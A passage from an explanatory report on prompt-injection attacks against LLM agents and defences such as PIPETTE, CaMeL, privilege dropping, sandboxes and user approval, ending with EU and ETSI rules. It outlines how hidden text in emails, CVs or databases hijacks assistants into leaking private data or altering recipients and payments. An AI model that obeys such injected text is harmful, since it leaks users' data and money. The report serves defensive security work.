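The results for GPT-5 Mini show most clearly why a fixed attack is a poor test. The fixed attack never succeeded against the model without an added defence, while the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases. A developer could have added a useless filter to this model and truthfully reported an attack success rate of zero. Geng, Yin and colleagues likewise note in *PIArena* (2026) that many defences first reported as effective later proved less robust against varied attacks. A convincing test has to give attackers time to study the defence and respond to it.

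The study is weaker evidence about products with several layers of protection, because Nasr and colleagues mainly tested the defences one at a time. However, they also report getting past combined filters, and they paired several filters with MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist prompt injection. With one of those filters, PIGuard, the search succeeded in 64% of cases against MetaSecAlign and 61% against ordinary Llama, so the training gave no measurable extra protection in that test.

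A product can also restrict the agent's tools or close the account of someone who makes hundreds of failed attempts, but the study didn't test those measures. It also left out designs that fix the agent's plan before the model reads outside text, because its attacks couldn't have worked against them on most of the tasks. The 90% figure therefore shouldn't be read as the chance of breaking into a finished product.

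### When more training attacks give a weaker defence

If fixed attacks make poor tests, they may also make poor training material. A developer can use an automated attacker to collect thousands of successful attacks for training, but *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) found that a larger collection can produce a weaker defence.

The researchers ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks, rewarding it when it finished the user's task without following the attacker's instructions. They tested both copies on 40 other tasks, using three kinds of attack that neither copy had been trained on.

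Under the most successful of the three attacks, the copy trained on the larger collection followed the attacker in 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other copy. The researchers think this happened partly because the tools kept repeating a few techniques. Once a tool learns to fool the agent by claiming the user's task is already finished, it earns a reward each time it does so again. Both tools have features that encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

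The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The 47.5% and 27.5% figures represent 19 and 11 tasks. He and colleagues also tested another model and another training method, for four comparisons in all. The larger collection did worse in three of them, but the other three gaps were only one or two tasks each. The tools also differed in how they sampled attacks, and the researchers don't claim that repetition was the only cause.

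Their remedy, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, and the system reduces these descriptions to a list of 32 basic techniques. Another model then scores how well the known techniques explain each new attack, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. If that score is E, the tool receives

bonus = S × (1 − E)

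where S is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. A reworded copy of an old attack earns almost nothing, and so does a novel attack that doesn't work. The system updates its list every 25 training steps, so the tool can't keep collecting the bonus for the same discovery.

This tool found 8,299 successful attacks, more than either of the others. A copy of Qwen3-4B retrained on them the same way followed the attacker's instructions in 20% of the 40 tasks. A large collection can therefore be useful if it is varied enough. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) advises customers whose vendor says it tested an agent against thousands of successful attacks to ask how many were really different.

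PIPETTE also has the agent check, before each action, whether the latest outside text contains an instruction and whether its planned tool calls serve the user's request. During training, the system compares how likely each token of the agent's reply would be if the agent had been told to ignore the attack or to obey it, and rewards tokens that are more likely when it is told to ignore the attack. This feedback is more precise than a single score for the whole task, and a single score can teach the agent to give up whenever something looks suspicious.

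With both parts in place, fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models. He and colleagues also ran two adaptive searches, with up to about 250 tries per task, on the 40 tasks. The stronger search gave these results:

| Model | Hijacked without PIPETTE | Hijacked with PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 5.0% |
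| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | 10.0% |

The retrained models completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Qwen3-4B even improved slightly, from 61.86% to 64.95%.

The adaptive results call for caution. There were only 40 tasks, so 10% means four tasks. The researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already fooled an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the sample is a stress test and doesn't estimate typical risk. The attacker model was also small and had no instructions about how PIPETTE works.

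A stronger attacker might do much better against PIPETTE. In the same test, He and colleagues hijacked an 8-billion-weight version of MetaSecAlign in only 12.5% of tasks, whereas Nasr and colleagues reached 96% against the 70-billion-weight version with a similar search, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the attacks and allowing up to 800 tries. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size, and a small model may be worse at carrying out the attacker's task. PIPETTE is a promising training method, but no one has yet attacked it with similar resources, so it is uncertain how well it would hold up.

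### What a defender gains from a lower success rate

A defence can fail against a determined attacker and still stop most attempts. In one scenario from Nasr and colleagues' competition, 11.1% of participants' submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro using step-by-step reasoning. With MELON, the rate fell to 0.4%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need six tries for an even chance of success without MELON and 173 with it. But an attacker who learns from each failure needs far fewer. When the adaptive search beat MELON with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it took a median of 20 tries, compared with 13 without a defence.

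Forcing an attacker to make more attempts helps most when those attempts are expensive or visible. A scammer who can reach a stranger's assistant only by email would have to send many suspicious messages, which the provider might notice. Mass attacks would also have fewer victims. At the competition's rates, sending one email to each of 1,000 assistants would hijack about 111 of them without MELON and about four with it.

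Lowering an attack's success rate helps less if the attacker can practise elsewhere. A scammer could open an account with the same email assistant, send messages to his own mailbox until one worked, and then send only that one to the victim. He would have to spend some time preparing, but the provider's only warning would be the failed attempts in his own account.

The remaining risk also depends on what a hijacked assistant can do. Four successful attacks in a thousand might be tolerable if the assistant only drafts replies that the user reads before sending. If it can pay invoices without the user's approval, those four attacks could empty four bank accounts, so the developer needs a payment limit that still holds when the model is fooled.

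## Limiting what a fooled model can do

A payment limit works no matter what the model writes. David C recommends a more general rule, from an exchange on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger can't search the user's mailbox, so a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

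### The privilege-drop rule in the email assistant

The print shop can write to the user, and it can do little else. If the assistant has the same privileges while the print shop's email is in its prompt, it loses most of its features:

| Feature | Could the print shop do this itself? | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the user when the meeting is | Yes, by writing to her | Stays |
| Suggest a reply for her to read | Yes, in the same way | Stays |
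| Search the rest of the mailbox | No | Goes |
| Check her calendar for a clash | No | Goes |
| Send a reply in her name | No | Goes |
| Delete or move messages | No | Goes |

The assistant could still answer the user's question about Thursday's meeting, but the user would have to send the reply herself. Summarising a whole inbox is even harder, because if the prompt contains emails from ten people, the model should have only the privileges that all ten share.

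*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a result close to this rule, using software to check each step. The proof covers agents that commit to a plan before they read anything untrusted. It compares such an agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and checks, but whose model never obeys outside text. The real agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from the imaginary one.

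Suppose a user lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. By this definition, it is a leak if hidden text gets the assistant to send a password reset code along with the calendar, but not if it gets the assistant to send only the calendar, because an ordinary request would have had the same result.

Dongol showed that an agent is secure in this sense if the software permanently removes every tool an injected instruction could use, no later than the agent's first read of untrusted data. This holds however easily the model is fooled. The proof assumes that each injected instruction causes a single tool call, that when the model follows an instruction doesn't depend on the user's data, and that the attacker can't time the agent's messages precisely.

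If the agent reads the print shop's email, then opens a bank statement and only then loses its send tool, an instruction hidden in the email can make it send the statement before the tool is removed. Removing the tool after the agent reads the email but before it opens the statement can also be too late, because the agent's memory may already hold something private.

The drawback is that the agent can't send a reply after reading the email, even if its plan includes one. Dongol's test doesn't measure this loss. An agent with no tools would pass it, so a developer also has to check how many tasks the agent can still complete.

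### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, lets the assistant keep its send tool by deciding how to use it before reading any email. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design, which builds on his own proposal from 2023. For the user's request about the print shop, CaMeL might produce a program like this:

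```
email = latest_email(sender=contacts["print shop"])
time = quarantined_model("When is Thursday's meeting?", email, output=Time)
show_user(time)
send_email(to=contacts["print shop"], body="I'll be there on Thursday.")
```

It works in four steps:

1. A privileged model writes the program. It sees the user's request and the list of tools, but never the email.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and attaches a tag that records where the email came from and who may read it.
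3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the time of the meeting. The interpreter gives the answer the same tag as the email, because the answer came from it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. The policy for sending mail might allow any recipient from the user's contacts but require her approval for an address that came from an email.

If the print shop's email contains a hidden request for the user's bank statement, the request has no effect, because no line of the program fetches the statement. Even if the email completely fools the quarantined model, the model can only return a time.

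The tags fix a weakness in Willison's 2023 design, which had the two models but no tags. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. In that design, hidden text in the notes couldn't add a step to the plan, but it could replace Bob's address with the attacker's. With CaMeL, the address is tagged as coming from the notes, so the interpreter requires the user's approval before sending anything.

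Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, use simpler tags that make the tracking easy to follow. Each value has a confidentiality level C and a trust level I. In the simplest case, where the levels form a single scale, a value z made from x and y gets

C(z) = max(C(x), C(y)) and I(z) = min(I(x), I(y))

The software allows a tool call only if the tool may receive data as confidential as its input and doesn't require more trust than that input has. A summary of both the bank statement and the print shop's email is as confidential as the statement and as untrustworthy as the email, so the software would block a call to send it. If the email determines whether a step runs, that step also inherits the email's low trust.

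CaMeL's tags can express more, such as a list of people who may read a document. But someone has to write a correct policy for each tool, and a mistake in any policy could let data out.

### What CaMeL costs

The CaMeL paper says the system "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. Later tests support this for security but not for usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own design. *AgentSys* (2026) also reports no successful attacks on CaMeL and a completion rate of about 30%. Both papers promote rival designs, and the *SecureClaw* team had to adapt CaMeL's code to run its test, so CaMeL might do better in independent tests.

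By themselves, 629 failed attacks rule out only success rates above about 0.5%, and only for attacks like those in the benchmark. The design is better evidence of security, because the program is finished before the email is opened, so the email can't add a line to it.

CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) tested it on 200 AgentDojo cases, and the average time per task rose from 6.3 seconds without a defence to 81.7 seconds with CaMeL, because the model has to write code repeatedly. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens on a typical task.

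Girrens and Wang tested a system that plans in advance, with and without data tracking. Without tracking, it completed 53% of AgentDojo tasks, and four of 949 attacks succeeded. With tracking, no attacks succeeded, but the system completed only 29% of the tasks. Checks on the tracked data stopped about half of all runs, usually because the plan passed text from an outside source to a tool that required trusted input. Many legitimate tasks require this. For example, an assistant that pays an invoice has to take the amount from the invoice.

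Tracking prevented only four attacks, but these results may understate the case for it. AgentDojo's attacks mainly try to give the agent new instructions, which a fixed plan already stops. An attacker who only wanted to change the account number on an invoice would probably get past a fixed plan much more often. Girrens and Wang also used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, and a stronger one might write plans that pass more of the checks.

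### What CaMeL doesn't protect

The quarantined model can still give a false answer. Hidden text could make it report that the meeting is at three o'clock instead of ten, or write a false summary. The interpreter would record that the answer came from an outside email, but it would not detect that the answer was wrong.

The same problem affects messages the assistant sends. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. Hidden text in a calendar entry can't change the recipient, but it can rewrite the message unless a policy prevents it.

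CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so it gives no protection if the user pastes hostile text into that request. And the privileged model can't plan the steps for some requests in advance, such as "Do whatever the print shop asks in its email."

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked it to send Julie a summary of some job applicants on Slack, a workplace messaging service. One agent fetched the records from a database that contained a hidden instruction. The coordinating agent handled the records safely as data, but put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions and also emailed the records to an outsider.

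The researchers' fix sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the fix. Agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, but the drop was smallest for the most capable models.

Agents that operate a computer through screenshots need much longer plans, because the planner can't see the screen and has to prepare for anything that might appear on it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) found that these plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for AgentDojo. The paper's system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers couldn't add steps to a plan, but they could choose which of the planned steps the agent took. For example, if the plan told the agent to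 close any cookie notice, an attacker could disguise an advertisement as one and get the agent to click it.

Long-term memory needs similar care. Suppose an assistant saves an invoice containing a scammer's account number on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay the invoice. Girrens and Wang's system stores the invoice's low trust level with it, so the planner receives only a description of the invoice, and the check on the payment still applies.

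### Simpler designs

Many products don't need a system as elaborate as CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways to apply it:

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Text in the results can't affect the model |
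| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | Change what goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer for its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another without tools reads the untrusted text | Change the text that the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | Change the values that the program handles |
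| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the removal |

Map-reduce would suit the recruitment assistant. A separate model could read each CV and return only a score. The applicant who hid white text in her CV might still get a score of 97, but she couldn't lower anyone else's score or make the assistant send an email.

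Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a quicker check for developers. It recommends that an agent have no more than two of these three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate with the outside world. If a task needs all three, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to validate them.

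Bankr's payment agent had all three, so under Meta's rule someone would have had to approve the transfer.

Meta suggests, among other measures, that an email assistant read only messages from trusted senders. An attacker can get around this by taking over the account of a user's friend, since messages from that account would still come from a trusted sender.

Meta also lets an agent change properties during a session. For instance, it could research a topic on the web and then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens private files. Dongol's examples show that this is safe only if the agent had nothing private in memory while on the web. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't prevent false answers or replace least privilege, the practice of giving each part of a system only the access its task needs.

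### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox is a restricted environment where a program can reach only certain files, commands and network addresses. Coding agents particularly need one because they run code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend replacing general commands such as `find` with tools that only search. This replacement would have prevented some of the attacks Will Vandevanter demonstrated.

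If an attacker gets a coding agent to read a secret key, the key is still safe as long as the agent can't send it anywhere. But an agent with no network access can't install packages or read documentation online. Developers often compromise by allowing a short list of addresses, and they then have to consider how an attacker could use each one. EchoLeak sent data out through an approved Microsoft service, and an agent that can post to GitHub could publish a stolen key there.

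A sandbox protects what is outside it. If the developer puts a customer database inside so that the agent can analyse it, the agent can still reveal customers' details in its charts and answers.

OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), points out that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without settling which actions it is authorised to take. The email assistant's login might allow it to delete every message, although the user asked only about a meeting. *ToolFence* compares each tool call with the calls that the task should need and sends only the unexpected ones for review. It averaged 10.3 seconds per task, about an eighth of CaMeL's time.

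### Asking the user

The user can stop many attacks if the assistant shows her each important action and waits for her approval. This works only if her approval is limited to that particular action. In Dongol's example, an agent needs approval before it uses its send tool. The user approves a reply, but before the agent sends it, a hidden instruction makes the agent send private data under the same approval. This uses up the approval, so her own reply never goes out. The software should tie her approval to the exact recipient and text.

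People also tend to approve too readily. Suppose the assistant asks for approval 40 times a day, and one request in 10,000 results from an attack. The user will see one of these requests about once every 250 days. By then she will have learned from thousands of harmless requests that she can press "yes" without reading.

Experts make such mistakes too. Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing message in 2025 while jet-lagged. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that a user may not understand a technical command, and that it's hard to check an email properly on a voice device. Even a careful reader can miss data that an attacker has hidden in a draft using invisible characters.

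The assistant should therefore ask for approval rarely, and mainly for actions that are hard to undo. Messages to colleagues should also need approval. They can't leak data outside the company, but a message in the user's name could persuade a colleague to approve a payment or ignore a security alert.

### Logs and incident response

David C recommends recording enough to recognise suspicious activity, which may mean the model's full input and output as well as every tool call. In *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)*, Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues (2026) at the security company Neural Trust propose a single checkpoint for all of a product's traffic, including tool calls. The checkpoint could block a call, remove part of an answer or alert someone. It would also keep track of each conversation to detect attacks spread over several messages. A checkpoint that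 uses models to recognise attacks has the same weaknesses as other classifiers.

Complete logs also contain the full text of people's private emails, so a company has to protect its logs as carefully as the mailboxes. Wiz, for example, found a DeepSeek database full of logs open to the internet.

If the logs show that the assistant has sent someone's bank statement to a stranger, the provider should first switch off the send tool and cancel the assistant's access tokens. It should then save the hostile email and the records of what happened. It can search other mailboxes for the same email and delete any notes the assistant saved after reading it. It also has to tell the affected users.

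If the provider only updates the model or filter to recognise the original attack email, a reworded one might work the next day. Removing a permission the assistant didn't need is a more lasting fix.

### How much autonomy is worth the risk

A developer who wants a strong security guarantee currently has to accept an assistant that does less or checks with the user more often. Some developers will reasonably accept some risk instead, just as companies keep using email even though employees sometimes fall for phishing. Very strict safeguards can also backfire if users switch them off or move to a product with weaker ones.

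The case is strongest when the possible loss is small and the company can repay it. A rough estimate is

expected loss = number of attacks × success rate × loss per success

Suppose attackers send 1,000 hostile emails a year to an assistant that pays invoices, 0.5% of them succeed, and each success costs £2,000. The expected loss is £10,000 a year. If the software limits each payment made without approval to £100, the expected loss falls to £500, although the model is as easy to fool as before. The provider could refund that amount to the victims.

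The estimate is less reliable than it looks. If attacks are profitable, criminals will attack more often and improve their methods, so the first two numbers will rise. The provider may also be tempted to accept a risk that falls mostly on its customers.

Some losses also cannot be compensated. If a hospital let an assistant read patients' emails and change their prescriptions without a doctor's approval, one successful attack could kill someone. David C's view that some uses may not suit language models applies well here, and he warns that no product or appliance can remove the remaining risk. The problem is the combination of untrusted text and dangerous powers, so the hospital could still use a model to sort the emails or draft replies for a doctor to check.

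Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They think that general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable security guarantees, but that developers can secure agents built for a specific job. Models have become harder to fool since they wrote this in 2025, but still offer no guarantee.

### What standards and laws require in December 2026

David C based his advice on TS 104 223, a specification for securing AI systems from the European standards body ETSI. Its successor, EN 304 223, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems (ETSI, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)*, 2025). ETSI (2026) announced the standard in January and named data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the risks it addresses. According to Cyber Compliance Watch's *ETSI EN 304 223*, it has 13 principles and covers five phases, from design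 to end of life. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will be binding, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It requires them to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour or output by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, security measures must address poisoned data, tampered models, inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks on confidentiality. The list doesn't name prompt injection, but prompt injection fits the description of an outsider changing a system's behaviour.

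These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. This group includes AI used in employment, so it would probably cover the recruitment assistant but not the email assistant. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report (2026) explains that the delay gives standards bodies time to publish detailed compliance standards.

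The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and devices sold in the EU, along with the remote services they depend on, but generally not a chatbot that exists only as a website. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting through the *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, an online system run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each report goes to ENISA and a national response team at the same time, as ComplexDiscovery explains. Most of the Act's other requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

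itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives the deadlines as 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for the main notification. For a vulnerability, a final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. That last deadline suits a flaw with a patch better than a model that attackers can fool again with new wording. The duty also depends on real attacks. Researchers discovered EchoLeak, and there was no evidence of malicious use, so a similar discovery today wouldn't require a report of an actively exploited vulnerability.

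In the United States, NIST has started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry standards, open-source protocols and research into the security and identity of agents. The law firm Pillsbury reported that deadlines for public participation fell in March and April 2026. The initiative doesn't itself place any legal duty on the companies that build or use agents.
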